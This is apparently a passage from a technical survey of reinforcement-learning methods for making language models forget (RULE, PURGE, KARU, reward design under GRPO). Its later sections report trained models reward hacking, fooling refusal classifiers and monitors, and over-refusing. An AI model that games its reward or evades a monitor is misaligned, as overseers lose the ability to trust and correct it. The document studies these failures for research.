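The two methods designed to find the right weights did no better than chance, and SimNPO was only marginally better. Precision scores were almost the same for the other details and for the 7B model. In the 7B model, SimNPO lowered MMLU by 25 to 31 points, while the oracle never lowered it by more than 1.5. Gradient ascent, which ruined whole models in earlier experiments, did little harm when it could change only the weights that held the details.

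Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details and asked for the forgotten ones 200 times. AlphaEdit and MemFlex models generally leaked many email addresses, SimNPO models leaked fewer, and the oracle's models leaked the fewest. The researchers see this as a sign that precise changes erase knowledge instead of hiding it. However, precision doesn't fully explain resistance to the attack, because SimNPO's precision was near chance and it still resisted as well as the oracle did for phone and licence numbers.

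The test's artificial design may also be unfair to localisation methods. AlphaEdit and MemFlex look for whole components, while LACUNA scatters each group's details over individual weights at random. Measuring precision only inside the components they edited did not improve their scores, but they might still do better on knowledge that a model has learned through ordinary training. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge may not be concentrated anywhere. They suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training, but this, like the "sinks" of natively unlearnable models, only helps developers who plan for deletion before training.

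## Training a model to forget with a reward

Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of prewritten answers. Reinforcement learning doesn't need prewritten answers. The model generates an answer to a prompt, a reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Training with a reward helps with a problem that Yao and colleagues ran into. Their gradient ascent run made the recorded harmful answers practically impossible, but the model still wrote other harmful answers. A reward function that detects harm would penalise those too, because it scores whatever the model currently writes. The designer still has to decide which answers deserve a high score. Some reward functions penalise forbidden content and score all other answers equally, while others favour a particular reply, such as a refusal.

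### The link to gradient ascent

Training is on-policy when it uses answers that the current model has just written. It tries to raise the average reward *J* of these answers. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, give the standard formula for its gradient, which for whole answers is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

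Suppose one forbidden answer has a reward of −1 and every other answer has a reward of 0. If the model gives the forbidden answer with probability *p*, the average reward is −*p*, and the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J=-\,p\,\nabla_\theta\log p$$

Gradient ascent on the same answer moves the weights along −∇log *p*. On-policy training moves them in the same direction but multiplies the step by *p*, because the penalty applies only when the model gives the answer.

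| Probability of the forbidden answer | Gradient ascent multiplier | On-policy multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 0.000001 |

Training therefore pushes less against the answer as it becomes less likely, and the average reward can't rise above zero. Wang and colleagues got a similar effect for single tokens by multiplying each token's loss by its probability. NPO's weight also shrinks, but it depends on how far the answer's probability has fallen from its original value.

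One drawback of the fading is that training does little to remove knowledge that the model rarely expresses in reply to the training prompts, even if some other prompt would bring it out. In practice, the software estimates the average from a few samples. If the model gives the forbidden answer once in a thousand attempts and writes eight answers per prompt, that answer will turn up for fewer than one prompt in a hundred.

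Penalising one answer still doesn't determine which answer replaces it. In the earlier example of Harry Potter's best friends, penalising only "Ron" would move most of the probability to "Hermione", as gradient ascent and NPO do.

A reward function can penalise both names. The model gives "Ron" a probability of 0.60 and "Hermione" 0.39, so *J* is −0.99. The push on each token's logit is *p*(*R* − *J*), which is −0.006 for "Ron", −0.004 for "Hermione" and about +0.01 in total for the other tokens. Probability moves away from the books, but very slowly, because 99 per cent of the samples receive the same penalty.

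### Early uses of a reward

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used rewards to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, unlearn habits such as toxic language. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The model continues a set of prompts, and the reward function scores each continuation.
2. The software sorts the continuations by reward and divides them into equal groups. Each group has its own label, an invented token.
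3. The model trains on every continuation with ordinary cross-entropy, with the group's label in front of the prompt. A KL term keeps it close to the original model.

Afterwards, the software always puts the best group's label in front of the user's prompt. With *r_k* for the label of group *k*, *D^k* for its continuations and *p*₀ for the original model, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D^k}\Big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x,r_k)-\beta\sum_t D_{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t},r_k)\big)\Big]$$

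The model learns which label bad text belongs to, not to avoid such text altogether, so Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the labels of the worst groups before releasing a model. Training on the best group alone reduced toxicity further, but the share of distinct word pairs in the output fell from 0.79 to 0.43.

For toxicity, the reward came from Perspective, a Google service that rates how rude or disrespectful a text is. Training with Quark cut the chance that at least one of GPT-2's 25 continuations of a test prompt was toxic from 52 to 3.5 per cent. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, reached 4.4 per cent and did slightly more damage to fluency. Perspective also scored the test, so the test could miss toxicity that Perspective overlooks. Human raters found a smaller difference, judging Quark's text less toxic than the original GPT-2's in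 21 per cent of comparisons and more toxic in 7 per cent.

To reduce repetition, the model was rewarded for the share of distinct word sequences in its text. This training raised a diversity score from 0.04 to 0.35. An older loss that directly lowers the probability of repeated tokens reached 0.61, and combining the two reached 0.67. A reward is most useful when the designer can score a finished text but can't define a loss for each token.

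*Preserving Privacy Through Dememorization* (Kassem, Mahmoud and Saad, 2023) presents DeMem, a method for making a model forget memorised text. It rewards the model for continuing a training passage in words that differ from the original. The survey *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023) describes an earlier study by Kassem alone, which used PPO on GPT-Neo, the model family Jang and colleagues had used. In that study, the reward was higher when the continuation was less similar to the original, as measured by a version of the BLEU score. Training made the models' continuations less similar to the originals, especially in larger models, without reducing the general quality of their text.

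Kassem and colleagues report that DeMem balances privacy and performance better than earlier methods. But a paraphrase can receive a high reward and still contain someone's telephone number, so the reward is better suited to protecting copyrighted wording than private information.

### How GRPO compares answers

PPO usually needs a second trained model to predict how much reward to expect, so that training can favour answers that do better than expected. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, doesn't need this second model. The language model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group. Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, write it as

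$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where *G* is the size of the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the reward is 1 for an answer without forbidden content and 0 for a leak, and one of eight answers is clean. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the clean answer has an advantage of 0.875/0.33, or about 2.65. Each of the seven leaks has an advantage of about −0.38.

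| Clean answers out of eight | Advantage of a clean answer | Advantage of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight answers leak, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This happens often at the start of unlearning. For example, a model that gives a clean answer 1 per cent of the time produces at least one in only about 8 per cent of groups. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero when the rewards are all equal.

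Dividing by the standard deviation makes a rare leak count for more, but the pressure against leaking still gets weaker as leaks become rarer. With groups of eight and a small leak probability *p*, the average multiplier is about 2.65*p*, compared with *p* in the simple on-policy calculation.

The full objective adds two safeguards:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{ref})\right]$$

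Here ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. With ε = 0.2, once training has raised the probability of a token in a good answer from 0.10 to 0.12, raising it further brings no benefit until the model writes new answers. The KL term keeps the model close to a reference model. When the reward only penalizes unwanted answers, this term is the main influence on what the model writes instead.

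### RULE: learning when to refuse

In *RULE*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025; not the team that proposed NPO) chose in advance what the model would say in place of the answers it was meant to forget. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse questions about one person and keep answering questions about others.

A model that knows Stephen King well almost never refuses to talk about him, so at first GRPO would have no good answers to compare with the bad ones. RULE therefore begins with a warm start, training the model on refusals that name the person, such as "I'm not certain about Stephen King." After this stage the model can refuse, but it also refuses some similar questions it should answer.

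To correct this, the researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite the forget questions so that each one asked about another real person. A question about King's first novel might become one about J. K. Rowling's. The model then trains on both kinds of question, and can't earn a high reward on both by refusing everything about novelists. The reward function has two branches, one for forget questions (*D_f*) and one for these boundary questions (*D_b*):

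$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12[\text{refuses}]+\tfrac12[\text{names the person}] & x\in D_f\\[4pt]\tfrac12[\text{does not refuse}]+\tfrac12[\text{ROUGE}(y,y_{orig})>\tau] & x\in D_b\end{cases}$$

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The software detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "don't know" and "not sure". For boundary questions, it also checks whether the answer *y* overlaps enough with the original model's answer, *y_orig*. The next table applies the formula to possible answers to "Where was Stephen King born?"

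| Answer | Refuses | Names King | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm not familiar with Stephen King. | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| I don't know. | Yes | No | 0.5 |
| Stephen King was born in Portland, Maine. | No | Yes | 0.5 |
| He was born in Portland, Maine. | No | No | 0 |

The third answer reveals the fact but gets the same reward as the plain refusal above it. A model could even get the maximum reward by saying it isn't sure and then giving the answer, which would be reward hacking.

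Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested RULE on RWKU, the benchmark about famous people. RULE used 12.1 per cent of the forget tokens and 8.03 per cent as many retain tokens as the standard methods with a retain term. Training took about half an hour per person on four A100 processors. In the table, lower scores are better for questions about the forgotten person, and higher scores are better in the other two columns. Naturalness is a language model's rating of how readable, helpful and truthful the replies about the forgotten person are.

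| Model | Forgotten person | Naturalness | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9 | 70.6 | 87.6 |
| SimNPO | 40.1 | 30.5 | 76.5 |
| NPO with KL term | 45.4 | 72.8 | 77.6 |
| Warm start only | 57.1 | 73.4 | 77.4 |
| RULE with GRPO | 27.7 | 89.1 | 73.7 |
| RULE without warm start | 71.4 | 65.7 | 85.2 |
| RULE without boundary questions | 19.9 | 25.4 | 23.6 |

The last two rows show why RULE needs both parts. Without the warm start, the model hardly forgets anything. With questions about an unrelated person in place of the boundary questions, it ends up refusing almost everything. The examples closest to the forbidden topic seem to matter more than the amount of retain data.

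In the paper's table, RULE forgets more than NPO and SimNPO but also loses more of the neighbouring facts, so it doesn't win on both, although the paper's title claims an optimal trade-off between forgetting and retention. Its advantage disappeared when Xu and colleagues reran the methods on the same base model. RULE with GRPO scored 32.5 for forgetting (lower is better) and 71.9 for neighbouring facts, while NPO without a retain term was slightly better on both, at 31.5 and 72.1.

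RULE has a clearer advantage in the quality of its replies. When asked where Stephen King's family settled when he was 11, NPO's model repeated "11 years old?" and RULE's replied that it was not familiar with King. But the naturalness scores probably exaggerate the difference. The grading instructions give "I don't know" the lowest mark for helpfulness and a refusal that names King the highest, which favours the kind of reply RULE was rewarded for.

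On MUSE's Harry Potter books, RULE almost eliminated correct answers about the forgotten material and scored 55.6 on retained questions. Xu and colleagues measured 71.0 for the original model on MUSE and 55.6 for RULE, a substantial loss. Zhang, Jin and colleagues give the original model's score on retained questions as 55.2, which would mean that RULE did no damage. However, all three of their scores for the original model may come from the wrong test, because they are identical to those in the earlier table for MUSE's news articles.

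In *ASRU*, Guang, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted this two-stage design to models that process images as well as text. Their warm start changes the model's internal activations instead of training it on written refusals. They show the model synthetic faces it has never seen to learn what its activations look like when it doesn't know someone, then shift its activations for the people to be forgotten in that direction. GRPO then teaches the model which similar questions it should still answer. They report that forgetting improved by an average of 24.6 per cent over existing methods.

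### PURGE: a list of forbidden words

Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026), in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, used a simpler reward. Their method, PURGE, builds a list of forbidden names and phrases from the model's own answers. They asked the model RWKU's questions about a person, then had GPT-4 extract from its answers the names and concepts that describe that person. After checking the results by hand, they kept the 50 most descriptive entries.

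The reward is 1 if an answer contains no term on the list and 0 otherwise. This reward is verifiable because a fixed search can compute it without another model's judgement. If the list contains *The Shining*, an answer that names the book scores 0, but one that describes King's novel about a haunted hotel without any listed term scores 1. The list for King shown in *Beyond Binary Rewards* also includes the author's name. A reply such as "I'm not familiar with Stephen King" would therefore score 0 under PURGE, but it would receive the full reward under RULE.

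PURGE has no warm start and no boundary questions. An empty reply, a change of subject and an invented biography would all receive a reward of 1 if they contained nothing on the list. Only the KL term discourages such replies, by keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour.

The researchers tested PURGE on Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights. *Beyond Binary Rewards* later repeated the experiment with 20 people and 1,500 training steps. The table gives RWKU scores as percentages, and its last column averages the two tests of neighbouring facts.

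| Model | Fill in the blank | Direct questions | Adversarial prompts | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.3 | 52.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 |
| NPO | 29.6 | 25.7 | 36.9 | 44.4 |
| PURGE | 42.8 | 42.2 | 48.1 | 51.9 |
| Original, later study | 65.7 | 53.9 | 62.9 | 57.1 |
| PURGE, later study | 37.2 | 36.5 | 40.8 | 48.1 |

In the first study, PURGE preserved neighbouring facts but removed much less of the target knowledge than NPO. In the later one, it removed considerably more but also damaged neighbouring facts. The two studies report different scores for the original model, so their results are not directly comparable. Together, they suggest that PURGE preserved neighbouring facts in the first study partly because it removed so little.

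PURGE caused very little forgetting on TOFU. Its forget quality was about 10⁻¹⁹, compared with 10⁻²² before unlearning and 10⁻¹⁰ for NPO, and the model's utility was almost unchanged. Some of the gap may arise because PURGE trains only on answers the model generates, while TOFU's truth ratio compares the probabilities of given answers.

Zaradoukas and colleagues say that PURGE needs up to 46 times fewer tokens per person than competing methods. This figure counts only the text used to build the forget set, not the answers the model writes during reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that PURGE takes less computing power.

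They also offer a proof that each update shrinks the probability of a leak by at least a fixed fraction. It relies on the claim that a zero reward, together with GRPO's clipping, guarantees this reduction. But when every answer in a group leaks, every advantage is zero and the reward produces no change. Clipping also only limits how far an update can push a probability and doesn't ensure that it moves.

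A second proof shows that a model's usefulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by at most √(KL/2). For the measured KL divergence of about 0.05, that limit is about 0.16. However, the divergence was measured during training on questions about the person to be forgotten. Limiting the possible damage on other questions would require measuring the divergence on those questions too.

PURGE also gives the same reward to an answer with one forbidden name as to an answer with ten. If every answer in a group leaks, one that leaks much less than the others earns no extra reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* addresses this by giving partial credit.

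### Rewarding individual tokens

RULE and PURGE both give one reward to a whole answer, so a penalty for "Stephen King was born in Portland, Maine" falls on "was born in" as well as on "Portland". Xu and colleagues found that tokens carrying the relevant knowledge made up less than 10 per cent of the answers on RWKU. Their method, KARU, published in October 2026, rewards and penalises tokens separately.

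They started from an ideal in which the model predicts each token as a retrained model would. Minimising the KL divergence between the two models at one position has the same gradient as reinforcement learning with the token reward

$$r^*_t=-\log\frac{p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_{retrained}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the current model gives "Portland" a probability of 0.9 and the retrained model gives it 0.009. The reward for "Portland" is then −log 100, or about −4.6. If both models give "born" a probability of 0.8, the reward for "born" is zero.

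Since the retrained model usually isn't available, KARU keeps only the expected sign of this reward. On forget questions, tokens that carry forbidden knowledge get −1, tokens that belong to a refusal get +1, and all others get 0. On retain questions, the signs are reversed. The software finds the knowledge tokens by recognising names, so it may miss knowledge that isn't in the form of a name.

The penalty for "Portland" follows from the ideal, but the reward for refusing depends on the assumption that a retrained model would refuse more often. The retrained models in TOFU guessed instead. As in RULE, the designers chose refusal as the replacement.

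KARU includes two other changes. One spreads the probability over more tokens wherever the model writes a knowledge token, making it less certain there. The other trains more often on retain questions that resemble the forget set, because unlearning harms the model's answers to these most. Xu and colleagues added the changes to RULE one at a time, which separates the effect of the token rewards from the rest. The table gives the RWKU scores for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

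| Method | Forgotten person, GRPO | Neighbouring facts, GRPO | Forgotten person, PPO | Neighbouring facts, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULE, whole-answer reward | 32.5 | 71.9 | 30.3 | 61.4 |
| Token rewards added | 25.6 | 70.4 | 27.7 | 63.9 |
| Full KARU | 22.6 | 71.1 | 23.7 | 67.7 |

With GRPO, KARU improved on RULE's forgetting by 9.9 points, 6.9 of which came from token rewards, though these slightly reduced how well the model retained neighbouring facts. With PPO, token rewards accounted for only 2.6 of the 6.6 points gained, and the score on adversarial prompts worsened from 34.2 to 39.0. KARU took 1.43 minutes per training step, compared with 1.40 for RULE.

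The gain over RULE is smaller if RULE's published results are the baseline. Zhang, Jin and colleagues reported 27.7 for forgetting and 73.7 for neighbouring facts with GRPO, both better than in the rerun. Against those figures, token rewards alone improve forgetting by about two points but lose about three on neighbouring facts. But the full method also did well on other models. On Qwen2.5 7B, it lowered the forgetting score from RULE's 43.5 to 29.0, though the score for neighbouring facts also fell, from 49.6 to 46.8.

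Rewarding whole answers already concentrates the effect somewhat on knowledge tokens, because common words such as "was" appear in both good and bad answers and their rewards and penalties partly cancel out. Xu and colleagues used questions about Stephen King to measure how far predictions had moved from the original model's. After RULE, the KL divergence was 0.77 where the model was about to write a knowledge token and 0.25 elsewhere. After KARU, the figures were 1.13 and about 0.22.

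Most of this change occurred at the first token of each name or fact. The model became less likely to begin the forbidden phrase, but its predictions for the later tokens hardly changed, so a user who supplied the first token might still get the rest.

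## How the choice of reward changes what the model learns

The reward in PURGE, the method of Zaradoukas and colleagues, depends only on whether an answer contains a forbidden term, not on how much the answer leaks or what the model writes instead. Zaradoukas and colleagues later tested rewards that measure leaks more finely. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, tested rewards that favour different kinds of answer.

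### Partial credit for smaller leaks

Let *m_j* be the number of times the *j*-th forbidden term occurs in an answer, and *m* the total for all terms. Zaradoukas and colleagues compared three rewards:

$$R_{bin}=\mathbf{1}[m=0]\qquad R_{exp}=e^{-m/\tau}\qquad R_{PR}=\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_j w_j\,\mathbf{1}[m_j>0]\Big)$$

Each **1**[…] equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. PURGE uses the binary reward. The exponential reward falls with every forbidden term, and a smaller τ makes it fall faster. The third reward subtracts a weight *w_j* once for each forbidden term that appears, however often it does.

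These weights come from PageRank, an algorithm best known for ranking web pages. The software first links each forbidden term to others with a similar meaning. PageRank then models a random walk through this network, in which each step follows a link 85 per cent of the time and otherwise jumps back to the name of the person to be forgotten. Terms visited more often get higher weights. For Stephen King, his name and books such as *The Shining* and *The Stand* get the highest weights. An answer with two central terms weighted 0.9 each gets a reward of 0, while one with two marginal terms weighted 0.1 each gets 0.8.

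Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question about King and all of them leak, four with one forbidden term and four with two. The binary reward is zero for all eight, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. With τ = 0.5, the exponential reward is *e*⁻² = 0.135 for one term and *e*⁻⁴ = 0.018 for two. The mean is 0.077 and the standard deviation is 0.059, so the answers with one term get an advantage of +1 and those with two get −1. Training can then move the model towards answers with fewer forbidden terms before it has written any clean ones.

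### Faster forgetting, but little more of it

Zaradoukas and colleagues trained Phi-3 Mini for 1,500 steps on each of 20 people from RWKU, the benchmark about famous people. In the table, lower is better in the first three columns and higher is better in the last, which averages two tests of neighbouring facts.

| Reward | Fill in the blank | Direct questions | Adversarial prompts | Neighbouring facts |
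|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65.7 | 53.9 | 62.9 | 57.1 |
| Binary | 37.2 | 36.5 | 40.8 | 48.1 |
| Exponential, τ = 0.5 | 37.9 | 38.2 | 41.7 | 48.5 |
| PageRank, plain | 39.7 | 35.4 | 39.3 | 46.5 |
| PageRank, softmax | 34.6 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 48.6 |

According to the paper's abstract, both new rewards consistently beat the binary one, but the exponential reward scored slightly worse than the binary reward on all three forgetting tests. The PageRank reward scored better only after the researchers passed its weights through a softmax, which spreads them more evenly over the terms. Even then, its lead was between 1.5 and 2.6 points, while scores for different people typically varied by 14 points or more. The researchers also tried seven ways of setting the weights on the same benchmark and used the best one for their main result, which probably inflates that result slightly.

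Plain PageRank may have done worse because of how it weights the person's name. If the name has a weight of 1, every answer that includes it gets a reward of zero, whatever else the answer reveals, just as under the binary reward.

The clearest benefit of the softmax version was speed. After 100 steps, it had reduced the forgetting scores by an average of 25.2 per cent, compared with 13.3 per cent for the binary reward. By step 500, its average reduction was 37.1 per cent, which the binary reward did not reach until step 1,500.

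### Testing the convergence argument

Zaradoukas and colleagues also offer a theorem about why finer rewards are faster. If *p* is the probability of a clean answer, the number of training steps *T* needed to reach a given level of forgetting should scale as

$$T_{bin}\propto\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\qquad T_{exp}\propto\tau^2\qquad T_{PR}\propto 1$$

The idea behind the first formula is sound: a binary reward teaches little when nearly all answers leak or nearly all are clean. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that if *k* of *G* answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest 0, the size of GRPO's update is proportional to

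$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

With eight answers, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 when one answer is clean and zero when all eight agree. If each answer is clean with probability *p*, all *G* answers in a group agree with probability *p^G* + (1 − *p*)*^G*. A model that gives a clean answer 5 per cent of the time therefore learns nothing from about two-thirds of its groups of eight.

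The second formula is wrong. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the scale of the rewards, so a smaller τ does not produce larger advantages just by making the rewards differ more, as the formula assumes. In the example with eight leaks, the advantages are +1 and −1 for every value of τ. The formula also implies that lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.1 would make training 25 times faster. But as τ approaches zero, the exponential reward becomes the binary reward, which is the slowest according to the same theorem.

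The researchers' own experiment also contradicts the prediction. They tried six values of τ from 0.1 to 5. Forgetting was weak at 0.1, best at 0.5, and gradually worsened from 1 upwards. The table shows a possible reason. It gives the advantage of each kind of answer in a group where one answer has no forbidden terms, four have one, and three have two.

| τ | Clean | One forbidden term | Two forbidden terms |
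|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 0.5 | 2.60 | −0.21 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 2.02 | +0.31 | −1.09 |

At τ = 0.1, training treats both sizes of leak alike, as the binary reward does. At τ = 5, an answer with one forbidden term scores above the group's average, so training makes that leak more likely. The middle value avoids both problems. Changing τ therefore redistributes GRPO's training pressure among the answers in a group but hardly changes the total.

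Very small values of τ have another drawback. At τ = 0.1, the rewards for one and two forbidden terms are so small that a constant of 0.0001 in GRPO's denominator would shrink the advantages in the eight-leak example from 1 to about 0.19.

The exponential reward also stops improving on the binary one once every answer in a group contains at most one forbidden term. The group then has only two different rewards, and GRPO computes the same advantages from them as from 0 and 1. This may help explain why the exponential reward ended no better than the binary one. The PageRank reward can still distinguish between answers with one forbidden term, because it penalises a central term more than a marginal one.

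Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate trivial differences. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes this for a product recommendation system whose reward is the share of people who named the suggested item. If only one suggestion in a group was named by anyone, it receives the same advantage whether one of 40 people named it or all 40 did. One such run diverged after about 850 steps, although another trained normally once the researchers controlled output length.

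### Four rewards, four kinds of answer

The binary, exponential and PageRank rewards all give their maximum score to any answer that contains none of the listed terms. Finer scoring can help a model learn to produce such answers sooner, but it doesn't determine which of them the model will give.

Balbastre and colleagues changed what the reward favours. One of their questions asks which martial art Bruce Lee created and how Lee influenced entertainment. A model could answer it, refuse, or write about martial arts in general without revealing anything about Lee. The researchers wanted this last kind of reply, which they call a broad-topic answer. They compared four rewards:

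- Word avoidance is PURGE's binary reward, with forbidden terms taken from PURGE's lists.
- Anti-refusal multiplies the word-avoidance reward by 0.4 + 0.6*N*, where *N* is the probability, according to a classifier, that the answer is not a refusal. An answer without forbidden terms earns 0.4 if it is clearly a refusal and 1 if it clearly isn't.
- The rubric relies on GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, to judge each answer.
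- Refusal rewards an answer with the classifier's probability that it *is* a refusal. The researchers included it as a contrast.

For the rubric, the judge answers five yes-or-no questions. A fixed rule then sets the reward, using the first row of the table that matches the answers.

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| The classifier detects a refusal | 0 |
| Reveals information specific to the person | 0 |
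| Centres on the person or on the expected answer | 0.1 |
| Evades with boilerplate or filler, but contains something useful | 0.2 |
| Evades with boilerplate or filler and is not useful | 0 |
| Not useful for some other reason | 0.4 |
| Useful, but not about the broader topic | 0.6 |
| Useful and about the broader topic | 1 |

The team trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes to forget ten people, one at a time, for up to 150 steps. They then asked each model 60 new questions about the person, and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, labelled the answers. An answer can receive more than one label, and it counts as a leak if it reveals information specific to the person. The next table shows the median percentage across the ten people for models that had a short supervised warm start before GRPO.

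| Reward | Model size | Helpful on the broad topic | Leaks | Refuses or avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word avoidance | 0.5B | 5.8 | 2.5 | 98.3 |
| Word avoidance | 1.5B | 1.7 | 0.8 | 99.2 |
| Word avoidance | 3B | 60.0 | 32.5 | 73.3 |
| Word avoidance | 7B | 95.8 | 50.0 | 18.3 |
| Anti-refusal | 0.5B | 90.8 | 57.5 | 20.0 |
| Anti-refusal | 1.5B | 97.5 | 30.8 | 37.5 |
| Anti-refusal | 3B | 95.0 | 45.0 | 32.5 |
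| Anti-refusal | 7B | 97.5 | 36.7 | 45.8 |
| Rubric | 0.5B | 98.3 | 0.8 | 70.8 |
| Rubric | 1.5B | 99.2 | 3.3 | 60.8 |
| Rubric | 3B | 98.3 | 1.7 | 82.5 |
| Rubric | 7B | 98.3 | 1.7 | 77.5 |
| Refusal | 0.5B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Refusal | 1.5B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Refusal | 3B | 6.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Refusal | 7B | 9.2 | 6.7 | 95.0 |

Rewarding word avoidance produced opposite behaviour in small and large models. The two smallest learned to refuse almost everything, although the reward does not mention refusals. The 7B model kept answering, and half of its answers revealed something about the person. When the same model was trained with the rubric instead, only 1.7 per cent of its answers did.

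About a third of the 7B model's answers still included the person's name or a recognisable variant, so not all of its leaks were rewordings, and longer training might have suppressed more. Results also varied widely between people. For word avoidance at 7B, the middle half of the leakage rates ran from 13.8 to 62.1 per cent, while for the rubric it ran from 0.4 to 2.9 per cent. Balbastre and colleagues trained each combination only once, but the gap between the two rewards is large enough that considerable random variation between runs would not erase it.

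The comparison favours the rubric in one respect. The test measures whether models give helpful broad-topic answers without leaks, which is what the rubric rewards, and the warm start had already trained the models on such answers. The researchers used a different judge for the test, so the rubric's success can't be due only to the quirks of GPT-5.4 nano, but both judges come from the same company and may share some errors.

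### Why good answers counted as avoidance

The model was helpful in 98 per cent of its answers, yet 78 per cent were marked as refusal or avoidance. Many answers counted as both because the rubric's refusal or avoidance label also applies to answers that avoid the topic without refusing, such as an essay on martial arts that never says what Bruce Lee created.

The label still describes a real drawback. At 3B, only 1.7 per cent of the rubric model's answers helped with the user's question. The rest changed the subject, and the rubric discourages the model from saying so, because an answer that the classifier recognises as a refusal scores zero. A short statement that the model won't discuss Lee, followed by some background on martial arts, might serve the user better, but it could score zero.

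The rubric doesn't check facts either. One answer about martial arts earned the full reward even though it listed *Street Fighter* and *The Last Samurai* as films that featured karate. The answer was also generic and broke off mid-sentence.

### Shortcuts and the choice of judge

Some models earned high rewards for answers their designers did not want. A 1.5B model trained with the anti-refusal reward but without the warm start answered a question about Karl Marx and the Industrial Revolution with an apology, a claim that it had to obey an "Edict on Maintaining Internet Information Security", and an offer to help with something else. The classifier failed to detect this refusal. In the median case, models of this size trained this way refused or avoided every test question.

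With the refusal reward, a 7B model learned to get the reward without refusing. When asked how Marlon Brando's method acting had influenced film, it replied "This method is transformative," which the classifier scored as a refusal.

A word search takes little compute and is predictable, but it misses paraphrases and aliases. A classifier covers more wordings, but the model being trained can learn to use the ones it misclassifies. A language model can recognise a fact in new words, but it needs more compute. The rubric runs took about 32 hours of processor time, compared with 21 for word avoidance, partly because the rubric encourages longer answers.

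Penalising each shortcut may not solve the problem. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) found that when researchers penalised the reward hacking that a monitor detected, models kept hacking the reward, almost exclusively in ways the monitor missed. A developer therefore needs a final test that does not use the monitor from training.

GRPO can also magnify a judge's small scoring mistakes. Suppose seven answers score 0 and the judge gives the eighth 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had earned the full reward, even if the 0.1 was a mistake. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) finds that this division does harm when rewards are noisy and close together, and that leaving it out improved both the quality and the variety of a model's writing. Developers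 who use a judged reward for unlearning could try the same change.

### Why the benchmark scores looked alike

The four rewards compared differently on RWKU's own scores than on the new test. The table shows both sets of results for the 3B models, all with a warm start. The first column shows the change in RWKU's overall forgetting score, in points.

| Reward | RWKU forgetting score | Leaks (%) | Helpful on the broad topic (%) |
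|---|---|---|---|
| Word avoidance | −31.6 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Anti-refusal | −21.7 | 45.0 | 95.0 |
| Rubric | −21.8 | 1.7 | 98.3 |
| Refusal | −26.1 | 0.0 | 6.7 |

A developer who relied on RWKU alone would choose word avoidance and see no difference between the rubric and anti-refusal, which leaked in 45 per cent of its answers. RWKU measures how many of the correct answer's words appear in the model's reply. Refusals, changes of subject and nonsense all count as forgetting because they lack those words. A reply that reveals some other fact about the person can score just as well.

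But RWKU may also have detected something that the new test missed. At 7B, the refusal reward lowered the forgetting score by only 3.6 points and the rubric by 13.6, although both models rarely leaked in the new test. Balbastre and colleagues took their training and test questions from the same collection of long, open questions, while RWKU also uses fill-in-the-blank sentences and adversarial prompts. The models may have learned to avoid leaks mainly when answering the kind of question they were trained on. The rubric's leakage rate of 1.7 per cent is therefore good evidence about similar questions, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of prompt.

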